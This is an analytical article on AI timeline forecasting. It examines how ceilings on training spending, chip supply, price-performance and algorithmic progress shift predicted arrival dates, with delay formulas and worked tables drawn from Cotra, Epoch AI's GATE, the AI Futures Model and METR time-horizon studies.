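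The investment rule is the weak point, because Davidson admits it rests on "hacky assumptions" and not on a model of what investors stand to gain. Actual investment has grown faster than the rule implies. Over the past two years, capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has doubled about every 15 months. Compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Either AI has already passed the 6% threshold or investors are responding to what they expect it to do. The size of the largest training run has not kept pace with spending, though, since the largest known run still dates from 2025.

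### How much investment GATE would justify

Epoch AI's GATE model gives investors' expectations a much larger role. An imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses how much to invest, rather than following a rule. According to Epoch AI's technical paper, the planner divides output among consumption, computing, research and other capital to maximize the value of the world's consumption over time. The planner faces extra costs for building quickly but does not have to persuade lenders.

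The planner may put more than 10% of world output into computing, about 50 times the March 2025 level, according to Epoch AI. It spends most of this before AI earns much, to bring automation forward. With the default settings, it immediately puts a fifth of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

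Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that full automation would let AI capture much of this. If AI captured all of it, a $25 trillion investment would pay for itself, ignoring interest, by bringing full automation forward six months.

The same arithmetic shows why no one invests that much. If an investor thinks the plan has a one-in-ten chance of working, it has to bring automation forward by five years to break even. If the investor would also collect only a tenth of the gains, that rises to 50 years.

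Potlogea and Ho doubt the $25 trillion. Returns are uncertain, and developers may capture only a small part of the benefits. Investors may also expect regulation or special taxes, or may not know what it would cost to automate physical work. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that developers undervalue the benefits of their research, initial investment barely changed. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They could not identify the main cause of the remaining gap, and say the model may contain errors that investors can see. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

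That conclusion is about how much investment would be worthwhile, which is a poor guide to how much anyone will provide. The industry also couldn't absorb that much money quickly. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for 500 gigawatts of data centers, but the world's lithography machines could make chips for at most 86 gigawatts in 2026. Some of the money would go to new factories instead, but those take years to build. A forecaster who uses GATE's investment as the spending ceiling is effectively assuming that money will never be the limit, so the forecast depends on the supply ceiling.

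### Going around a hardware ceiling

Better algorithms don't require a larger budget or more chips for the final training run. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates, from about threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process. One estimate for small models is only 1.5-fold.

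This range matters a great deal once physical compute stops growing. The table assumes a forecast that requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. It compares a world where the physical compute of the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year with one where it stops growing today.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years if compute keeps growing | Years if compute stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
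| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

At the faster rates, even an immediate halt in hardware growth would delay progress by only a year or two. Anthropic's experience fits the faster rates better than the slow ones. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not get much larger. His remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

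The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, is the most detailed forecast built around this possibility. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the model extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, then adjusts it for changes in research inputs. The forecasters set the future growth of compute and research staff in advance. They assume that growth in both will slow because chip production, investment, energy and the supply of researchers may not keep up.

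The slowdown has a fairly modest effect. With median parameters, the forecasters' new model moves the date when AI outperforms the best human programmers from January 2027, in their previous model, to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of this five-year delay. Recognising that software research needs compute for experiments adds about one more, and a more cautious view of how much AI would speed up research before AI reaches that level adds about two.

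In most simulations, most of the progress comes from software, because research speeds up as AI does more of it, while hardware growth slows. AI first automates coding. It then improves at what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same hardware, so it can continue to help under a hardware ceiling.

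This could lead to runaway progress only if each doubling of research speed comes faster than the last. If only research taste improves, with no extra compute or better coding, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take six and a half years when each takes 20% longer than the last, and under ten months when each takes 30% less time. A compute ceiling would therefore matter a lot in the median case but very little in the fastest ones.

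In the AI Futures Model, AI does not speed up chip design, chip production or the wider economy, so the hardware ceiling is effectively fixed. Largely because of these omissions, one of the forecasters uses his judgment to raise the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. In GATE, AI can raise the ceiling but not readily bypass it. Potlogea and Ho note that algorithms in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in one year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% that year. Neither model alone includes both a ceiling that AI can raise and a way to bypass it.

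### Why better algorithms may need more hardware

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need chips. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. A ceiling on the total supply of compute would therefore limit experiments as well as training.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

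software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour includes work by AI. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. Accounting for that compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a compute ceiling would slow algorithmic progress. Suppose labour and compute have each been growing threefold a year and algorithms have improved at the same rate, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If compute stops growing, research effort grows by only 3^0.55 ≈ 1.8-fold a year, and algorithmic progress eventually slows to about that rate. A thousandfold gain would then take over 11 years instead of 6.3. To keep algorithms improving threefold a year, research labour would have to grow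 7.4-fold a year. AI might supply that labour, but AI researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them could leave fewer chips for experiments.

This formula always lets more labour make up for missing compute. In actual research, experiments may be a stricter bottleneck than the formula assumes, and attempts to measure how easily labour can replace compute have been inconclusive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and ties algorithmic progress directly to the growth of compute.

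Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(A, C) × C,

where C is training compute. If C stops growing, better algorithms help only until A equals C, and after that capability stays at C². Not every improvement depends on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, a technique for stabilising training that already helped the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common today.

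Davidson's November 2026 article, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how scale can bias measurements of progress. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and another the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. At 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the new algorithms do only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so they are 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the right one if compute has stopped growing.

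Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in between. But a small bias can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. In the invented example, if research inputs grew threefold over the same year, the return on research (growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in inputs) would change from 1.1 to 0.83. In the models Davidson discusses, progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below.

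### When a feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without outside help. They describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities around a loop to get its strength.

In the algorithmic loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research on algorithms. It sustains itself if

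return on research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take the return on research to be about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms to be about 6.5. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

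Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points on the index since it launched its coding agent in early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the strength of the loop is at most about 0.56. A loop this weak cannot sustain itself, but it amplifies progress from other sources. Each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, which in the long run multiplies the original gain by 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3. Research also seems to be responding more strongly to capability, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

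The economic loop is the one that would raise a spending ceiling. More capable AI increases output, which pays for more computing and leads to more capable AI. On the same figures, this loop could sustain itself through training compute alone if each point on the index raised output by about 15%. Companies report much smaller effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, so a ceiling tied to world output would hardly move for now.

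The loops' effects add up, so together they can sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. With the algorithmic loop at 0.56, the economic loop needs to supply only the remaining 0.44 to reach 1, or about a 7% rise in output per point. The required rise is smaller still if we count the extra experiments that a richer economy could pay for.

The same reasoning applies to a single company, with its budget in place of world output. The loop is much faster here, as the growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending suggests. But these budgets come mostly from outside investors rather than revenue, so they depend on expectations that can change quickly. A company also can't keep taking a larger share of the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI research could "run out of GDP" if productivity doesn't grow fast enough to keep paying for it.

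Physical capital responds to AI progress more slowly than money does. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines or buildings would raise world output only about sixfold, though they might speed up hardware research a hundredfold. Better chips still can't be made until factories are ready, and new data centers can't run until they have power.

AI progress could also lower a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecaster who allows for AI's success raising budgets should also account for the opposition it creates.

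### Choosing a ceiling for a forecast

A fixed ceiling is good enough for a forecast that ends before AI can do more than about a tenth of the world's work. By Davidson's formula, automating 10% of tasks raises output by 11% to 37%. Even with a 37% increase, training costs would reach the ceiling less than five months later than they otherwise would.

For later dates, it is better to link the ceiling to the output that the model itself produces:

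spending ceiling = share × last year's output.

Basing the spending limit on last year's output means that an AI system's economic gains can't fund the training run that creates it. The forecast still needs a separate limit on how fast the supply of chips and power can grow. If the share of output spent on training is drawn from Epoch AI's range, it should not also rise automatically as AI improves. That range already allows for developers being willing to spend far more than they do today, so raising the share again would count that willingness twice.

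The model also needs to link algorithmic progress to compute. Leaving the algorithmic trend unchanged when hardware growth stops means assuming that developers can keep improving algorithms at the same rate without compute growth. Reducing the trend from threefold to 1.8-fold a year, as the formula above implies, is a reasonable central case. Running the model both with no reduction and with no algorithmic progress would show how much the results depend on this assumption.

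Many forecasters will not want to model the whole economy just to set a ceiling. They can keep the ceiling fixed and make the forecast conditional, for example: "The median date is 2040, provided that AI has not raised world output by more than a third before then and that no training run costs more than 1% of that output." They can also check the condition against the rest of the forecast. The forecast is inconsistent if it predicts that AI can do half of all work in 2036 but still uses a ceiling based on an economy without AI.

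## Measuring how much the ceiling changes the timeline

A ceiling changes the forecast date only if the trend reaches it before effective compute reaches the requirement. If it does, effective compute grows more slowly from then on, and each tenfold cut in the ceiling delays the forecast date by the same number of years. A forecaster can calculate this delay from the growth rates alone, before running the full model.

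### The delay formula

Suppose the ceiling is on spending. Once it binds, only hardware price-performance and algorithms keep improving. A ceiling ten times lower leaves effective compute one order of magnitude lower at every later date, and these two trends have to make up the difference. If growth is in orders of magnitude per year, the delay in years is

1 / (price-performance growth + algorithmic growth).

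This compares two ceilings that both bind before arrival. To compare a ceiling with no ceiling at all, take the years between the date when it binds and the date when the unlimited trend would have reached the requirement. The delay is

those years × spending growth / (price-performance growth + algorithmic growth).

Neither formula gives the date when the ceiling itself binds, which depends only on spending growth and can move by quite a different amount.

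### A worked timeline

The following example uses round numbers from Cotra's model. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years. A dollar initially buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the first run uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The price of computing and the compute requirement each halve every 2.5 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that GDP stays flat, that algorithms made no gains before 2025, and that spending grows at its full rate until it hits the ceiling.

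Spending then grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and price-performance and algorithms by 0.12 each, for a total of 0.39. Without a ceiling, effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP after

(32 − 26.6) / 0.39 ≈ 13.8 years,

or in late 2038. The run costs about $120 billion, so a ceiling of $200 billion, which was 1% of US GDP when Carey proposed it, makes no difference.

A requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, by contrast, is not met by the time spending reaches the $200 billion ceiling in 2040, when effective compute is about 4 × 10³² FLOP. Cheaper computing and better algorithms have to supply the remaining 3.4 orders of magnitude at 0.24 a year, which takes another 14 years.

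| Spending ceiling | Spending reaches it | Effective compute at that date | Arrival if 10³² FLOP is enough | Arrival if 10³⁶ FLOP is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2038.8 | 2049.0 |
| $2 trillion | 2046.9 | 1.5 × 10³⁵ | 2038.8 | 2050.3 |
| $200 billion | 2040.3 | 4 × 10³² | 2038.8 | 2054.5 |
| $20 billion | 2033.6 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 2042.0 | 2058.6 |

The decimals show the spacing and don't imply that anyone can forecast to the month. In the last column, each tenfold cut from $2 trillion downwards adds 4.2 years, as the formula predicts. Going from no ceiling to $2 trillion adds only 1.3 years, because the ceiling takes effect just two years before the trend would have reached the requirement. The third column gives the largest requirement that each ceiling does not delay.

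Both compute requirements are within the range that forecasters take seriously. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a median of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and considers 10³¹ as an alternative. A spending ceiling above about $50 billion doesn't affect the forecast date if the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP, but at 10³⁶, choosing a ceiling of $20 billion rather than $2 trillion changes the date by eight years.

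Letting the economy grow changes little. If the $200 billion ceiling rises by 3% a year, as Cotra assumed for GDP, the 10³⁶ date moves from 2054.5 to 2053.0.

Growth rates matter much more. Algorithms have improved several times faster than Cotra expected, so a given error in the ceiling shifts the timeline less. The next table applies the formula to the rates discussed in earlier sections, with price-performance rising 1.3-fold a year in every row but the first.

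| What continues after spending stops growing | Remaining growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Delay for each tenfold cut in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, as above | 0.24 | 4.2 years |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 0.89 | 1.1 years |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.59 | 1.7 years |
| Algorithms slow to 1.8-fold for lack of experiments | 0.37 | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | 0.11 | 8.8 years |

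The Grok 4 run of 2025 used roughly $500 million and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year from there and algorithms improve threefold a year, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2025 algorithms is met in 2034.6 without a spending ceiling. A ceiling of $200 billion delays that to 2036.3, and one of $20 billion to 2038.0. A hundredfold disagreement about willingness to spend, from $2 trillion to $20 billion, therefore moves the date by less than three and a half years.

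### Ceilings on price-performance and algorithms

Cotra caps price-performance at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a level that would not be reached until about 2078 at her initial rate of improvement. If spending is capped at $200 billion and algorithms have kept improving, effective compute at that date is 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The ceiling would change the timeline only if the compute requirement were larger than that, and even the estimate based on all of evolution is centred on about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Replacing her ceiling with the central sixteen-bit limit for conventional chips, which would be reached in 2062, would still leave the timeline unchanged for every requirement below about 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

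The ceiling on algorithms takes effect much sooner. Cotra's model limits algorithmic progress to between two and five orders of magnitude, depending on which biological anchor sets the requirement. The worked timeline leaves this limit out. If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, algorithms reach a limit of three orders of magnitude in 2050. If spending also stops at $200 billion, only price-performance is still growing, and a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is met in 2059 instead of 2054.5. With a limit of two orders of magnitude, it is met in 2067. Once only price-performance is growing, each tenfold error in the algorithm or spending ceiling shifts the date by 8.3 years.

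Ceilings on all three factors also imply a largest possible training run. If GDP stays flat, the limit is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, from spending of $200 billion at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar and a thousandfold gain from algorithms. The model reaches this limit in 2078 and stays there. A price-performance ceiling that hardly affects the median can therefore determine how much probability the forecast assigns to "never".

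### Putting tournament forecasts into Cotra's model

Hadshar tested the effect of growth rates separately from that of at least one ceiling. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements and her spending limit of 1% of GDP, since the 2022 forecasting tournament had no question about either. Hadshar then replaced Cotra's forecasts for spending, computing prices and algorithms with figures based on the superforecasters' medians.

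Using the superforecasters' median estimates moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that a large enough training run would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the chance by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. The superforecasters' most aggressive estimates gave a date of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a date after 2100. Besides slower spending growth, the main cause of the delay was a slower fall in the price of computing.

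The 1% limit had almost no effect on the 2090 result. Spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $17 billion by 2100, less than a tenth of 1% of US GDP, so a limit ten times lower would not have changed the result. With Cotra's own inputs, however, spending reaches the limit in about 2040.

A simplified version of the model shows which inputs mattered. With Cotra's inputs, including a flat $200 billion spending ceiling and a limit of three orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress, it reaches a requirement of 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2050. Replacing all five inputs with the tournament's moves the date to 2085, reasonably close to the full model's 2090. The table shows the effect of changing each input on its own, first with the others set to Cotra's values and then with the others set to the tournament's.

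| Input | Cotra | Tournament | Delay with Cotra's other inputs | Delay with the tournament's other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spending | $1 billion | $35 million | 0 years | 13 years |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 years | 8.4 years | 9 years | 22 years |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| Starting FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | −1 year | −2 years |
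| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 0 years | 0 years |

With Cotra's other inputs, the choice of starting spending doesn't change the forecast, although the two figures differ by a factor of 29. Spending that doubles every two years reaches the $200 billion ceiling by 2050 from either figure, and the forecast after that doesn't depend on the starting point. With the tournament's other inputs, spending never reaches the ceiling, so the lower starting figure delays the forecast date by 13 years. A binding ceiling therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the trend leading up to it.

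The two columns also rank the inputs differently, with prices first in one and spending growth first in the other. A forecaster who changes one input at a time should do it from more than one starting point, because the results may depend on the starting point.

Faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the arrival date in either column because, at both speeds, algorithms reach their limit of three orders of magnitude before that date. Hadshar likewise found no significant change after lengthening the tournament's algorithmic halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. Without a limit on algorithms, the simplified version still gives 2050 with Cotra's inputs but gives 2057 with the tournament's, so most of the 35-year gap disappears.

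The test is therefore good evidence that growth rates can move a median by decades while the spending ceiling stays the same. It isn't evidence that ceilings are unimportant, because slow growth kept spending far below its ceiling, and the ceiling on algorithms probably accounted for much of the result.

The 2090 figure also doesn't represent what the superforecasters believed. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 (defined by a 15% jump in world output in one year) was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The tournament's questions also differed from Cotra's inputs in several ways. For example, it asked about algorithmic efficiency only for image classification.

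*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* leaned towards Cotra's forecast of spending growth, but both forecasts it compared have so far been too low. Costs growing 2.4-fold a year double in less than ten months, so a ceiling binds much sooner than either set of inputs suggests.

### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

The calculations so far depend on an unknown compute requirement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* avoids this by forecasting a measured capability, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of completing a task to the time a human expert needs for it, which also gives horizons at other success rates, such as 80%. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

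The study connects this trend to compute in three steps. It assumes that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where A is the algorithmic factor and C is training compute. Next, it assumes that algorithms improve through experiments that need compute, and that ideas get harder to find as A rises. Under the standard economic model of research, the growth rate of A then settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute.

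If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the two assumptions combine to give

growth of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

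The study estimates γ at 0.454 and takes r to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. Together, these values imply that multiplying research compute by ten makes the horizon about eight times longer.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on more or less data than their size called for.

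That is decent support over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also bends slightly downward at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive.

The estimates of future compute use OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. These follow the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. With this slowdown, one-month horizons at 50% reliability arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

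As in the worked timeline, harder milestones are delayed more because more of the distance to them remains when growth slows. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by about two years and a one-month horizon by about four. On the old trend, going from a week to a month takes roughly 1.2 years. If the slowdown adds two years to that, the horizon is growing at less than 40% of its old rate. The delays are rounded, so the true rate could be noticeably different.

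The choice of reliability therefore matters as much as that of task length. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, and that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. A forecaster who cares about such tasks should expect a longer delay than the headline figures show.

The study models slower growth, but its equation also works for a ceiling. In the model, reaching each horizon takes a fixed amount of research compute. If spending stops growing at a ceiling, compute can grow only through price-performance, at about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, so a ceiling ten times lower delays every later milestone by 8.8 years. This delay, shown in the bottom row of the earlier table, is five times as long as it would be if algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute.

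The difference comes from the assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This assumption rules out self-sustaining software progress, so the researchers limit the forecast to the period before any such progress begins. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year, and this check is little help in judging that case, which matters most.

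Another appendix allows γ to fall as compute rises, consistent with the slight bend in the data. This raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the main results are a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute diminish.

Later work questions whether a constant γ fits all task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. The past trend includes the easier range, so it may overstate how far a given amount of compute will extend the horizon from here.

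Uncertainty about the horizons matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or 1.2 doublings. That would move the timeline by about eight months on the old trend, and by closer to two years if growth slows as much as the study implies.

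The horizon has also grown faster than the study assumed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it grew tenfold a year, the recent pace according to *METR Time Horizons*. The faster pace may be temporary, since that article attributes it to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that cannot continue for long.

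On either path, the one-month milestone at 50% reliability comes before or soon after OpenAI's compute growth is expected to slow, so the four-year delay could shrink to almost nothing. The slowdown could still delay the 80% reliability milestone, which comes later.

Forecasters may struggle to check any of this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities had become harder to measure.

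### How to report a ceiling's effect

A forecast with ceilings should let readers see what each of them does to the date. The following runs are enough for most models:

1. Run the model with all its ceilings, then with each one removed in turn, then with none.
2. Raise each ceiling tenfold and lower it tenfold, leaving the others alone.
3. For every run, give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date.
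4. Give the share of draws in which the ceiling binds before arrival.

The next table does this for the worked timeline's spending ceiling, which has a central value of $200 billion. Only the compute requirement is uncertain. It has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10³⁴ FLOP and an 80% interval from 10³⁰ to 10³⁸. Price-performance and algorithms have no ceiling.

| Spending ceiling | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Draws in which it binds first |
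|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2033.7 | 2043.9 | 2054.1 | 78% | |
| $2 trillion | 2033.7 | 2043.9 | 2058.6 | 73% | 35% |
| $200 billion | 2033.7 | 2046.2 | 2062.8 | 62% | 68% |
| $20 billion | 2033.7 | 2050.3 | 2066.9 | 49% | 90% |

A $2 trillion ceiling moves the 90th percentile by more than four years, but a forecaster who reported only the median would see no effect. The 10th percentile is the same under every ceiling because the easiest requirements are met before even the lowest ceiling binds. The choice of ceiling therefore matters here to someone planning for the 2050s, but not to someone planning for early arrival.

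The last column needs careful reading because the ceiling matters only if it binds before effective compute reaches the requirement. With steady growth, spending eventually reaches any fixed ceiling, so the share of draws in which the ceiling binds at some point tends towards 100% and is not very informative.

Every run should use the same random draws, because chance differences between runs can otherwise hide a small effect or create a false one. With shared draws, the forecaster can also subtract the date without the ceiling from the date with it in each simulated future, and report the typical delay where the ceiling binds.

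Removing ceilings one at a time can make them all seem unimportant. Suppose spending stops growing at $200 billion, and a chip shortage would have stopped it at $250 billion. Removing only the spending ceiling raises the limit by 25%, equivalent to about five months at Cotra's rates, and removing only the chip ceiling changes nothing. Measuring their combined effect requires a run with both ceilings removed.

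If some draws never reach the requirement, the forecaster should report their share and keep them in the percentiles. Under the earlier limits, which cap training runs at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, about 8% of the draws behind the table never reach it. Dropping those draws would make the forecast look earlier, and a tighter ceiling would mean dropping more of them.

Published models already do parts of this. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a web version of Davidson's model, includes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, a second one with a more aggressive distribution of compute requirements, and a report on which parameters matter most. One forecaster who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the 10th percentile for fully automated coding in 2027, the median in 2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile is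 about ten times the gap between the 10th percentile and the median, so reporting only the median would leave out most of the delay that a long compute slowdown could cause.

A sensitivity analysis can also fail to test the effect of the ceiling. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies one parameter at a time while drawing the others from their distributions. The speed of automation and the rate at which software improvements get harder have the largest effects. Compute follows a fixed schedule, growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, so the analysis does not test other slowdowns. By the median date in mid-2032, compute is only two or three times lower than it would have been without this slowdown. Showing whether the result depends on hardware would require testing an earlier or much sharper slowdown.

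Other inputs can change the timeline much more than the ceiling does. In the AI Futures Model, slower growth in compute and staff causes a one-year delay. Another parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and METR points out that changing it alone can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.
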